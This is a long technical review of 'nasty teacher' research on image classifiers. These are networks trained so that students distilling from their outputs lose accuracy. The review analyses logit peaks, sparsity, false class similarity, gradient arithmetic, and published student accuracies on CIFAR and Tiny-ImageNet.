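Kundu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the logits of their nasty ResNet-50 and found that the clusters for certain classes had moved closer together. Secondary peaks would have this effect. Suppose a normal teacher gives dog photographs logits of 10 for dog and 0 for truck, and truck photographs the reverse. The two groups are then 14.1 apart. If the nasty teacher gives dog photographs 10 for dog and 8 for truck, and truck photographs the reverse, the groups are only 2.8 apart. However, t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters,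 so the plot is only weak evidence that secondary peaks moved them.

On CIFAR-10, each network has only ten logits, and each logit has the same meaning in both networks, so t-SNE isn't really needed to compare them. A ten-by-ten table of average logits, with a row for each true class, would show which wrong classes had risen and by how much. None of the three groups published such a table.

### Is the change mainly in the last layer?

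Ma and colleagues infer from their plots that nasty training mainly changes the weights of the last layer. If they are right, an owner could make an ordinary classifier nasty with much less computation by retraining only that layer and freezing the rest. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the last layer has 5,130 parameters, about 0.05% of the network.

This is possible in principle, because a last layer with 512 input features can generally produce almost any set of average logits for ten well-separated classes, including a secondary peak for each class. But the plots are equally compatible with a change in the earlier layers. The features of dog photographs could shift in a direction that raises the truck logit while staying well separated from the features of real trucks. The logits would then change even if the last layer did not, and the t-SNE plot of the features would look much the same.

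t-SNE could miss even larger changes. It uses only the distances between points, and it adapts to their scale, so rotating all the features or doubling their size would make no real difference to the plot. Ma and colleagues didn't compare any weights. Doing so might not help much anyway, because two networks trained from different random starting weights differ in every layer even if both are normal.

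The claim about the last layer is a reasonable guess, but so far it rests on a picture. Retraining that layer would be a better test. One could freeze a nasty teacher's features and fit a new last layer to the true labels. If the outputs then resembled a normal teacher's, the old last layer caused most of the distortion. If the wrong peaks came back, the features must contribute to them.

### Do all images of a class get the same peaks?

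A few example images can't answer this, but Ye and colleagues measured something closely related across whole datasets. For each class, they average the softened outputs of all its images, and then compute how far each image's output is from that average. With $q_x$ for the softened output for image x and $s_y$ for the average over class y, the measure is

$$\text{spread of class } y = \text{average over images } x \text{ of class } y \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}(q_x, s_y)$$

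The spread is zero if every image in the class gets the same output. Ye and colleagues call this spread conditional mutual information, and their own defence trains a classifier to keep it low at every temperature. They compared the spread under different defences on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. At a suitable temperature, nasty teachers and the other existing defences had a higher spread than networks trained by the new method.

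A nasty teacher's softened outputs depend on the image as well as the class, so the wrong probabilities vary among images of the same class. The measure of spread can't distinguish a secondary peak that moves from one class to another from a peak that only changes height, since both would count as spread.

Ye and colleagues also plotted the outputs of a nasty ResNet-50 for three random CIFAR-100 classes, as points in a triangle with one corner per class. This plot is less informative about peaks because it leaves out the other 97 classes, where most secondary peaks would presumably be. They also sharpened the outputs by raising the probabilities to the power 4, which corresponds to a temperature of one quarter. An output of 93% against 7% would become 99.997% against 0.003%.

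### Peaks, sparsity and false similarity

In the slides for their talk, Ma and colleagues describe the nasty teacher's output as "sparse multiple peaks" that may give students a false sense of generalisation. This description combines three properties, each of which can occur without the others. An output has multiple peaks if at least one wrong class is nearly as probable as the correct one. It is sparse if most classes have almost no probability. It has false similarity if it ranks the wrong classes misleadingly, for instance by giving "truck" a higher probability than "cat" for an image of a dog.

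The table below shows made-up outputs for a dog photograph, with five possible classes. The last column gives the KL divergence between the altered and normal outputs, KL(altered ‖ normal).

| Output | Dog | Cat | Horse | Truck | Ship | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Several peaks only | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sparse only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
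| False similarity only | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

The sparse output and the output with false similarity have nearly the same divergence, although a student would learn very different things from them. So the divergences that Jandial and colleagues measured show that the outputs changed, but not how.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, took an ordinary trained classifier, kept its few highest logits and set the others to minus infinity, which makes the probabilities of those classes exactly zero. The "sparse only" row shows the result of keeping the two highest. Dog is still three times as probable as cat, as in the normal output, so the remaining similarity information is correct. Such outputs make it possible to test whether sparsity alone is enough to harm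 a student.

Raising the temperature makes secondary peaks higher relative to the correct class and eventually removes sparsity, but it never changes the ranking of the classes. For example, a nasty teacher's output can be sparse at temperature 4 and not at 50, but if "truck" has a higher probability than "cat" at one temperature, it does at every temperature.

The example images are decent evidence for several peaks, since three groups saw them in two architectures. The evidence for sparsity is mainly Jandial and colleagues' description of low-scoring classes at temperature 4. The evidence for false similarity is weaker still. Ma and colleagues say only that the peaks "might" be unrelated to what the network has learned about the classes, and the classes in their example, bird and dog, are both animals. A simple way to measure false similarity would be to rank the wrong classes for every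 test image by the nasty teacher's logits and by the normal teacher's, then calculate how well the two rankings agree.

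## Why do students that copy these outputs do worse?

A nasty teacher gives its highest score to the right class about as often as a normal network does, so a student that copied its outputs perfectly would be just as accurate as the teacher. In their 2022 work on sparse logits, Ma and colleagues say it is unclear why such outputs are catastrophic for students when they still contain the correct labels.

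The students' limited capacity can't fully explain why they do worse. On CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues distilled a nasty ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18. The teacher's weights would give this student 77.42% accuracy, but it reached only 74.81%, 2.63 points below its baseline.

Students often fail to copy ordinary teachers exactly, too. According to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a student's outputs often differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them, and difficulties in optimisation are a key reason. The student also trains on the teacher's outputs for a fixed set of images and has to generalise to others. Imperfect copying alone therefore doesn't explain why students of a nasty teacher do worse than students trained without a teacher, since students that copy a normal teacher imperfectly usually do better.

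### How hard the teacher pulls

Training adjusts the student through the gradient of its loss with respect to its logits. Write p and q for the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student at temperature $\tau_s$. The KL divergence depends on the student only through $-\sum_j p_j \ln q_j$, where $\ln q_j = z_j/\tau_s - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau_s}$. Its derivative with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/\tau_s$. The loss multiplies this by $\alpha\tau_s^2$, which leaves one factor of $\tau_s$. The label term needs the same calculation at temperature 1, so the whole gradient is

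$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \alpha\,\tau_s\,(q_i - p_i) + (1-\alpha)\,(\sigma(z)_i - y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With α = 0.9 and $\tau_s$ = 20, the usual setting for CIFAR-100, the teacher's coefficient is 18 and the labels' is 0.1. At temperature 4 they are 3.6 and 0.1.

The ratio of 180 to 1 greatly exaggerates a normal teacher's influence, because softening at temperature 20 brings all the probabilities close together and makes $q_i - p_i$ tiny. A nasty teacher trained at that temperature still gives some classes much higher probabilities than others after softening, so the difference stays large.

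For example, suppose there are 100 classes and the image is a dog. The normal teacher gives dog a logit of 15 and every other class 0. The nasty teacher gives dog 120, truck 118 and every other class 0. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to produce logits this far apart, but a network needs a spread of roughly this size to keep two dominant peaks among 100 classes at temperature 20. The student has just started training and gives every class a probability of 0.01. The table shows how strongly each part of the loss pushes up two of the student's logits.

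| Source of the push | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.10 | −0.001 |
| Normal teacher | 0.20 | −0.002 |
| Nasty teacher | 8.2 | 7.4 |

The normal teacher pushes the student's logits in the same direction as the labels, about twice as strongly. The nasty teacher pushes the truck logit up almost as strongly as the dog logit, and the labels have far too weak an effect to correct this.

### How a small error changes the answer

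Suppose the same student has trained for a long time and now matches the nasty teacher except for its dog logit, which is still off by 3.

| Student's logits for dog and truck | Predicted class | Teacher term of the loss | Label term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 118 (exact copy) | Dog | 0 | 0.013 |
| 123 and 118 | Dog | 1.01 | 0.001 |
| 117 and 118 | Truck | 1.00 | 0.131 |

The two errors add practically the same amount to the teacher term, although only one of them changes the prediction. The label term differs between them by only 0.13. Training therefore does little to steer a student that can't fit every image exactly toward errors that leave the prediction unchanged.

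With the normal teacher, the same error of 3 would be harmless because dog would still lead by 12, even though the error would be a fifth of the gap between dog and the other classes, compared with a fortieth for the nasty teacher. To predict as well as the nasty teacher, the student has to reproduce a very wide range of logits precisely enough to preserve a lead of 2.

This explains how correct outputs can produce wrong predictions. If this explanation is right, the student's additional errors should mostly fall on the teacher's secondary peaks, which could be checked by counting errors by class. It doesn't establish which of the several output properties the researchers have proposed causes most of the harm.

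### False similarity

Ma and colleagues hypothesize that the peaks mislead the student about which classes resemble each other. A student that has to give "truck" a high probability for every image of a dog would presumably learn features that dogs and trucks share, and these would be poor for telling new images apart.

A result from Jandial and colleagues suggests that a false ranking of classes is not enough to make students do worse. On CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 reached 71.43% accuracy when trained on labels alone and 63.67% with ordinary distillation from a nasty ResNet-18. When they softened the teacher's outputs much further, generally at temperatures of 50 or more, the student reached 74.04%. Raising the temperature never changes the order of the classes, so any false ranking remained. However, they also searched for the best weight on the teacher term, which may have contributed to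 the recovery.

A variant called the semantic nasty teacher is trained to disrupt the relationships between classes in the logits. If false similarity were the main cause, this variant should do more harm than the original. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Ye and colleagues, students under ordinary distillation averaged 73.8% with semantic nasty teachers and 73.6% with the original kind. This is weak evidence against false similarity as the main cause, because neither kind did much harm in those experiments.

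### Sparsity

In the 2022 work, Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity is the key. They tested this with what they call a Stingy Teacher, an ordinary network whose outputs keep the few highest logits and lose the rest. If M is the set of classes that remain, the teacher's probability is zero outside M, and the divergence reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_{i \in M} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

"Nasty Teachers" concludes that the student can't identify the differences between the classes in M and will "undoubtedly give a wrong prediction". This is too strong as stated, because the sum is still smallest when q equals p, and p gives the right class the highest probability.

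But a calculation with the normal teacher from the earlier example gives the argument some support. Suppose the owner keeps dog and 19 other classes. At temperature 20, dog then has a probability of 0.100 and each of the other 19 has 0.047. A student that gives all 100 classes equal probability has a divergence of 1.63. A student that has learned which 20 classes are in the set, but not which of them is the dog, has a divergence of 0.02. Learning which classes are in the set therefore accounts for nearly 99% of the possible reduction in divergence. The set is also partly arbitrary, since the 20th and 21st classes may have almost the same logit and change places from one image to the next.

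Ma and colleagues also compared three kinds of logits on CIFAR-100, named "stingy-sparse", "stingy-smooth" and "reversed". Judging by the names, the comparison separates sparsity from false similarity, because smoothing would remove the zeros and reversing would falsify the order.

Yilmaz and Keles (2024), in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, reran the Stingy Teacher next to a nasty one on CIFAR-100, with the stingy outputs keeping a fifth of the classes. ShuffleNetV2's accuracy fell from 72.10% to 50.49% when it learned from the stingy ResNet-18, and to 65.01% with the nasty one. A ResNet-18 student fell from 78.28% to 55.30% with the stingy teacher and 74.68% with the nasty one. The stingy outputs rank the remaining classes correctly, so a teacher can do great harm without suggesting false similarities between classes.

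The CIFAR-10 results are stranger. Nasty Teachers kept a tenth of the classes there, which taken literally is one class out of ten. The student's target would then be only the teacher's predicted class, which on training images is nearly always the label. Students still did badly, even though such a target has no wrong peaks to mislead them.

| Student | Training method | Labels alone (%) | Stingy teacher (%) | Change (points) |
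|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | Adam | 86.64 | 83.11 | −3.53 |
| ResNetC-20 | Gradient descent | 92.37 | 67.98 | −24.39 |
| ResNetC-32 | Gradient descent | 93.41 | 74.08 | −19.33 |
| ResNet-18 | Gradient descent | 95.03 | 92.47 | −2.56 |

If the target really was a single class, the cause must be how the loss uses it. When the correct class leads nine others by 10 logits, ordinary training has almost stopped, with a gradient of 0.0004 on the correct logit. At temperature 4, the student still gives that class a probability of only 0.575. The target is 1 and the difference is multiplied by 3.6, so the gradient is 1.5. The teacher term therefore keeps driving the student toward larger logits. The factor $\tau_s^2$ is meant to compensate for small gradients, but here the gradients aren't small and it amplifies them anyway.

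The training methods fit this explanation fairly well. The plain CNN was trained with Adam, which rescales each update so that the overall size of the gradient matters little, and it lost only 3.53 points. The two small residual networks were trained with ordinary gradient descent, where a gradient four times as large makes a step four times as large, and they lost about 20 points or more. But ResNet-18 also used gradient descent and lost little, so large steps can't be the full explanation either.

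The settings matter a great deal. Ye and colleagues also distilled a stingy ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Their student reached 78.96%, slightly above the 78.76% of a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher on smoothed labels. Yilmaz and Keles got 54.22% with the same pair of architectures. The two groups may have kept different numbers of classes or distilled at different temperatures or learning rates. Sparse logits therefore don't make distillation fail under every reasonable procedure, despite the title of the 2022 paper.

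Research on language models supports a milder version of the claim. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) proved that storing only a teacher's highest probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and found worse results in training. The bias is large in the dog example, where discarding 80 of the 100 classes raises dog's softened probability from 0.021 to 0.100.

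### Are nasty teachers sparse, and does that predict the harm?

Yilmaz and Keles measured how concentrated the softened outputs of several ResNet-18s were on CIFAR-100. They used entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. Their logarithms are evidently base 10, so 10 to the power of the entropy is the number of equally probable classes with the same entropy. The table gives this number for the two classes they report, and the change in students' accuracy compared with training on labels alone.

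| Teacher | Effective number of classes, class 0 | The same, class 10 | ShuffleNetV2 student (points) | ResNet-18 student (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.6 | 99.6 | +2.28 | +0.84 |
| Nasty | 1.8 | 5.1 | −7.09 | −3.60 |
| Trained stingy | 1.7 | 4.7 | −3.63 | −0.86 |
| Adversarial sparse | 60 | 36 | −28.85 | −12.38 |

The nasty teacher concentrates its softened probability on a few classes, while the normal teacher spreads it over nearly all 100. Two classes are a small sample, but they are much better evidence for sparsity than example images.

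However, the sparsity of a teacher's outputs does not predict how much it harms students. Yilmaz and Keles trained a network, the trained stingy teacher, to produce sparse outputs itself. Its outputs are about as sparse as the nasty teacher's, but it does roughly half as much damage to ShuffleNetV2 and a quarter as much to ResNet-18. Their own defence, the adversarial sparse teacher, has far less sparse outputs than the nasty teacher and does several times as much damage.

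The adversarial sparse teacher starts from a normal network's outputs for adversarial images, which usually peak on a wrong class. Yilmaz and Keles keep the top 7% of these logits and train the teacher to give similar outputs for the original image while still predicting the label. The trained stingy teacher uses the outputs for the original images instead. They also trained a version with adversarial images but no sparsity. The normal teacher, which uses neither, completes the four combinations. The student here is a ResNet-18 with a baseline of 78.28%.

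| Source of the wrong-class outputs | All classes kept | Few classes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 79.12% | 77.42% |
| Adversarial images | 79.69% | 65.90% |

(The top left cell is the normal teacher, which had ordinary training, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

Misleading outputs did no harm when they were smooth, and sparse outputs from the original images did little harm. Outputs that were both misleading and sparse lowered the student's score by more than 12 points. This is probably because high temperatures flatten a smooth output so much that a false peak barely rises above the other classes, while removing most of the classes makes the remaining peaks tall enough for the student to learn. If so, false similarity and sparsity are compatible explanations, and a nasty teacher, whose peaks are tall and possibly wrong, would do harm through both.

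How much the outputs vary within a class might also matter. Yilmaz and Keles picked a random image from each of the two classes and measured the divergence between its output and those of the other images. The mean was about 0.001 for the normal teacher, and 0.49 and 1.07 for the nasty one. They think low variation is bad for protection because it makes the outputs easier to learn. Ye and colleagues conclude instead that variation gives the student more information to exploit and leaves nasty teachers open to distillation. The measurements don't clearly favour either view. The outputs of the most harmful of the four teachers, the adversarial sparse one, varied less within a class than those of the nasty and trained stingy teachers, but more than those of the normal one.

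### The number of wrong peaks

Jandial and colleagues propose that each wrong peak adds to the student's confusion, so more peaks should make a better defence. As evidence, they compare an early-stopped nasty teacher with the networks they trained to differ from a finished nasty teacher. Those networks show more peaks in the example images.

All six students did worse when they copied the new networks than when they copied the early-stopped teachers. On CIFAR-10, the gap was widest for ShuffleNetV2, which reached 73.23% with the new network against 87.81% with the early-stopped one. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher was a ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 reached 54.00% against 62.95%, and the plain CNN reached 54.26% against 58.45%. The teachers' own accuracies matched less closely on CIFAR-100, at 75.44% for the new network and 76.2% for the early-stopped one, but that gap is too small to explain a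 nine-point difference between students.

So the new outputs are more harmful, but not necessarily because of the number of peaks. The new peaks may also be taller or on less plausible classes.

More peaks can't always be worse, because label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small peak, and it helps. Yilmaz and Keles varied the number of classes that shaped their adversarial sparse teacher, and its ResNet-18 student reached 63.30% with 5% of the classes, 65.90% with 7% and 66.77% with 10%. Fewer peaks did slightly more harm, while the teacher's accuracy stayed within 0.34 points. The height of the wrong peaks relative to the correct class seems a more likely explanation than their number, but none of these experiments varied one while holding the other fixed.

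### Students that become harmful teachers

A student that merely trained badly would be less accurate, but it would not necessarily harm the models it taught. To find out what else students of nasty teachers had learned, Kundu and colleagues used them as teachers. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, then distilled that ResNet-18 into a fresh one. The baseline accuracy for ResNet-18 was 77.55%.

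| Original teacher | Its accuracy (%) | First student (%) | Second student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ResNet-50 | 78.04 | 79.39 | 79.47 |
| Nasty ResNet-50 | 76.57 | 72.47 | 70.99 |

The second student never trained on the nasty teacher's outputs, yet it ended up 6.56 points below its baseline. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the first student had inherited the false sense of generalisation and become a nasty teacher itself. In their example images, the outputs of an ordinary student of the nasty teacher also have several peaks, which is consistent with this conclusion.

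Most of the accuracy is lost at the first step. The first student is 4.10 points less accurate than its teacher, and the second is 1.48 points less accurate than the first. Perhaps a student's version of the peaks is smoother and easier for another ResNet-18 to fit.

Whether a student passes the harm on to its own student depends on how it learned from the nasty teacher. Kundu and colleagues also trained a student that matched the nasty teacher only through an extra output attached partway through the network. It reached 77.43%, and its own student reached 79.22%, above the baseline. So a student becomes harmful only if it reproduces the distorted outputs at its final layer.

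### Poor teachers and copied errors

The teacher's mediocre accuracy probably isn't enough to explain why the second student did badly. The barely trained ResNet-18 of Yuan and colleagues was a far worse classifier and still helped its student.

The difference probably lies in the shape of the outputs. After one pass over the data, a network has low confidence on most images, so its softened probabilities are nearly flat, and matching them works much like label smoothing. The nasty teacher's outputs are far from flat even at temperature 20. The gradient from flat outputs mainly limits the student's confidence, so the labels still determine which class it favors. When the outputs peak at two classes, their gradient works against that of the labels whenever the student separates those classes by more than the teacher does.

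*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) supports the comparison with label smoothing. It reports experiments on more than 4,000 models trained on images, sound and text. The control experiments replaced the teacher with one that gives every class the same probability, and this often improved accuracy more than a real teacher did.

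"Nasty Teachers" also examines what students copy when they do come to resemble their teachers. It splits the test inputs into those the teacher gets right and those the teacher gets wrong, then compares the student's agreement with the teacher on each set to a control's agreement with the teacher. Where distillation made the student clearly more similar to the teacher, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers, and this gap grew as α increased from 0.1 to 0.9.

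We should expect some imbalance, because two good classifiers already agree on most of the inputs that one of them gets right, so agreement on those inputs can't increase much. The finding also concerns predicted classes, which a nasty teacher mostly gets right. Still, like the inheritance experiment, it shows that students don't filter out a teacher's mistakes. This helps the owner of a nasty teacher, because the method relies on students learning things that are false.

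Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures made students resemble their teachers less, but nasty teachers generally do more harm at higher temperatures, so this part of the result doesn't carry over easily. The difference may arise because softening makes a normal teacher's outputs uninformative, while nasty training is designed to create differences that survive softening.

### Why does MobileNetV2 collapse?

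None of these explanations predicts what happens to MobileNetV2, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to about 3% in the original experiments while other students lose a few points. Ma and colleagues say that lightweight networks suffer more because they rely more on the teacher's guidance. But ShuffleNetV2 has about half as many parameters as MobileNetV2 and lost only 6.68 points with the same nasty ResNet-18. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found cases in which larger students copied more of the teacher's errors.

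A more specific idea is that small students can't copy teachers whose outputs vary too much within a class. *A Good Teacher Adapts Their Knowledge for Distillation* (2025) presents a method that fine-tunes a large teacher's outputs within each class to suit a small student. With this method, a small residual network reached 72.70% on CIFAR-100, about 1.6 points above the best earlier method. A nasty teacher's outputs vary much more within a class than a normal teacher's, which could make them harder to copy, but this would apply to ShuffleNetV2 as well.

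An accuracy of 3% looks more like failed training than like a student that learned some wrong relationships between classes, and Jandial and colleagues describe students as diverging. Unstable training would also explain why the same student can collapse in one experiment and not in another. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 reached only 31.73% when Jandial and colleagues distilled at temperature 20 with an initial learning rate of 0.1, but 88.13% when Kundu and colleagues used temperature 4 and a rate of 0.05. The higher temperature and learning rate both allow larger steps. Jandial and colleagues' settings worked with a normal teacher, so the collapse seems to require both aggressive training settings and a nasty teacher.

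Like MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 can collapse. When Ye and colleagues distilled a nasty VGG16 into it on CIFAR-100, the teacher's outputs did little harm under ordinary distillation, where the student reached 72.44% accuracy, but the student reached only about 6% with two other methods. One of these changes the loss by splitting the KL term into a part for the correct class and a part for the wrong ones, and weighting them separately.

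*Markov Knowledge Distillation* (Yang and Ye, 2024) trained students from nasty teachers that beat students trained on smoothed labels, so the outputs still contain something useful. Unstable training might explain why MobileNetV2 collapses on CIFAR-100, but this is still a guess. Kundu and colleagues lowered the learning rate, and MobileNetV2 still reached only 7.13% accuracy at temperature 20. Repeating the distillation with a limit on the size of the gradients would test the explanation directly. If MobileNetV2 then lost about as much accuracy as ShuffleNetV2, the collapse would be a failure of optimisation that a copier could fix quickly.

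## How much accuracy do students lose, by dataset and architecture?

In the main experiments of Ma and colleagues, every student of a nasty teacher was less accurate than the same network trained on labels alone. The losses ranged from 1.72 to 67.57 percentage points, but every loss above 33 points came from one student, MobileNetV2. Excluding MobileNetV2, the median loss was 3.8 points on CIFAR-10, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 11.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

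### The set-up

The copier in these experiments has all the labelled training images and the teacher's full outputs. The distillation weight α is the usual 0.9, and τ_s equals τ_A, which is 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the other two datasets.

Most students trained with the same settings as the teachers. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 160 passes through the data, and the learning rate fell by a factor of 10 after passes 80 and 120. On the other datasets, they trained for 200 passes, and the learning rate fell by a factor of 5 after passes 60, 120 and 160. The plain CNN instead trained with Adam for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.001.

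Ma and colleagues give one accuracy per pair of networks and don't report how much it varies between runs. The finite test set also adds uncertainty. With n test images, an accuracy p has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 10,000 images, that is about 0.2 points at 95% accuracy and 0.5 points at 50%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### CIFAR-10

The teacher is always a ResNet-18. All figures are percentages, and the last column compares the nasty teacher's student with the student baseline.

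| Student | Labels alone | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 86.64 | 87.75 | 82.46 | −4.18 |
| ResNetC-20 | 92.28 | 92.49 | 88.01 | −4.27 |
| ResNetC-32 | 93.04 | 93.31 | 89.69 | −3.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 95.39 | 93.41 | −1.72 |

Even the undefended teacher, a normal ResNet-18, improved the three residual students by less than 0.3 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. The losses from the nasty teacher are much too large to be sampling error.

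The ranking of the students depends on whether we measure accuracy points lost or the percentage increase in errors. The plain CNN lost more than twice as many points as ResNet-18, but it also made far more errors to begin with. Its errors on the 10,000 test images rose by 31%, from 1,336 to 1,754, while ResNet-18's rose by 35%, from 487 to 659. ResNetC-20 did worst on both measures, with 55% more errors.

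### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, the losses are mostly larger:

| Teacher | ShuffleNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels alone) | 71.17 | 69.12 | 77.44 |
| ResNet-18, normal | 74.24 | 73.11 | 79.03 |
| ResNet-18, nasty | 64.49 (−6.68) | 3.45 (−65.67) | 74.81 (−2.63) |
| ResNet-50, normal | 74.00 | 72.81 | 79.65 |
| ResNet-50, nasty | 63.16 (−8.01) | 3.36 (−65.76) | 71.94 (−5.50) |
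| ResNeXt-29, normal | 74.50 | 72.43 | 80.84 |
| ResNeXt-29, nasty | 58.99 (−12.18) | 1.55 (−67.57) | 68.52 (−8.92) |

On Tiny-ImageNet, most of them are larger still:

| Teacher | ShuffleNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels alone) | 55.74 | 51.72 | 58.73 |
| ResNet-18, normal | 58.09 | 55.99 | 61.45 |
| ResNet-18, nasty | 23.16 (−32.58) | 1.82 (−49.90) | 44.73 (−14.00) |
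| ResNet-50, normal | 58.01 | 54.18 | 62.01 |
| ResNet-50, nasty | 41.84 (−13.90) | 1.41 (−50.31) | 48.24 (−10.49) |
| ResNeXt-29, normal | 57.87 | 54.34 | 62.38 |
| ResNeXt-29, nasty | 42.73 (−13.01) | 1.09 (−50.63) | 54.53 (−4.20) |

With each of the six nasty teachers, ResNet-18 lost the least accuracy of these three students and MobileNetV2 lost by far the most. MobileNetV2's final accuracy was between 1% and 4%, only a few times better than guessing.

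The ResNeXt-29 results on CIFAR-100 are inconsistent with the idea that lightweight students lose more accuracy because they rely more on the teacher. If that were the reason, the students that gain most from a normal teacher should lose most to a nasty one. The normal ResNeXt-29 raised the accuracy of all three students by nearly the same amount, between 3.31 and 3.40 points, but the nasty one lowered it by 12.18 points for ShuffleNetV2, 67.57 for MobileNetV2 and 8.92 for ResNet-18.

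Comparing students with their baseline also understates the defence's effect on a copier. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 80.84% when it learned from the normal ResNeXt-29 and 68.52% when it learned from the nasty version. That 12.32-point gap combines the 3.40 points the student would have gained over its baseline with the normal teacher and the 8.92 points it fell below that baseline with the nasty one.

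A copier can easily notice a collapse like MobileNetV2's by testing the student on a few hundred labelled images, and can then go back to training on labels. A loss of two or three points is harder to notice, because the copier has to train a second student without the teacher for comparison.

### Students identical to the teacher

A copier who guesses the teacher's architecture might hope to do better. With a normal teacher, such a student usually beats the teacher, and in these experiments it gained between 0.26 and 2.72 points over its baseline. With a nasty teacher it lost accuracy every time. The ResNet-18 pairs are in the tables above, and these are the others:

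| Dataset | Teacher and student | Labels alone | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 80.02 | 75.03 | −3.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 83.53 | 75.08 | −6.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 62.01 | 63.91 | 51.27 | −10.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 | 62.81 | 64.22 | 59.54 | −3.27 |

In three of these four cases, a student with the same architecture as its teacher lost slightly less accuracy than a ResNet-18 student of the same teacher. The benefit was too small to make copying worthwhile. On CIFAR-100, the ResNeXt-29 student reached 75.08%, while a much smaller ResNet-18 trained on labels alone reached 77.44%.

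The accuracy gap between students and their nasty teachers also varied widely. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ResNet-18 student was 13.04 points less accurate than its nasty teacher, while the ResNeXt-29 student was only 0.67 points less accurate than its own. Both students are the same size as their teachers, so a difference in capacity between student and teacher can't explain why one gap is so much larger.

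### Students larger than the teacher

A model's owner can't know which network a copier will use, and it may be larger than the owner's. Ma and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29 students from a ResNet-18 teacher.

| Dataset | Student | Labels alone | Normal ResNet-18 | Nasty ResNet-18 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.98 | 94.45 | 93.13 | −1.85 |
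| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt-29 | 95.60 | 95.92 | 92.20 | −3.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 79.94 | 74.28 | −3.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 82.14 | 78.88 | −2.97 |

With the same kind of teacher, ResNet-18 lost 1.72 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.63 on CIFAR-100. The larger students' four losses were all bigger, though some only slightly. ResNet-18 resisted better than the lightweight networks, but the students larger than ResNet-18 did not improve on it.

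Normal teachers can also lower a student's accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 0.53 points on CIFAR-10 when it learned from a normal ResNet-18. This could be chance, but other papers report smaller drops on the same dataset. Yilmaz and Keles found that a normal ResNet-18 lowered ResNetC-20 by 0.10 points and ResNetC-32 by 0.47, and Jandial and colleagues found a drop of 0.28 points for MobileNetV2. Distillation from a normal teacher helps little on CIFAR-10, so a drop of half a point there is poor evidence that a teacher is nasty.

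### The 2021 re-test

Kundu and colleagues trained their own nasty teachers and distilled ordinary students from them as a comparison for their own distillation method. They kept α at 0.9 and used the original temperatures, but trained the students for 180 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.05. The table gives their means and standard deviations over two random seeds, and the last column gives the corresponding change in the original experiments.

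| Dataset | Teacher → student | Labels alone | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Change | Original change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 95.15 | 95.38 ± 0.10 | 94.13 ± 0.18 | −1.02 | −1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 95.15 | 95.43 ± 0.11 | 94.38 ± 0.18 | −0.77 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | 94.90 | 95.15 ± 0.13 | 94.21 ± 0.04 | −0.69 | – |
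| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 77.55 | 78.96 ± 0.12 | 75.00 ± 0.14 | −2.55 | −2.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 → MobileNetV2 | 69.24 | 75.12 ± 0.08 | 7.13 ± 0.71 | −62.11 | −65.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 77.55 | 79.21 ± 0.24 | 72.28 ± 0.27 | −5.27 | −5.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | 78.04 | 79.56 ± 0.13 | 74.14 ± 0.85 | −3.90 | −3.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 69.24 | 75.28 ± 0.04 | 7.72 ± 1.57 | −61.52 | −65.76 |
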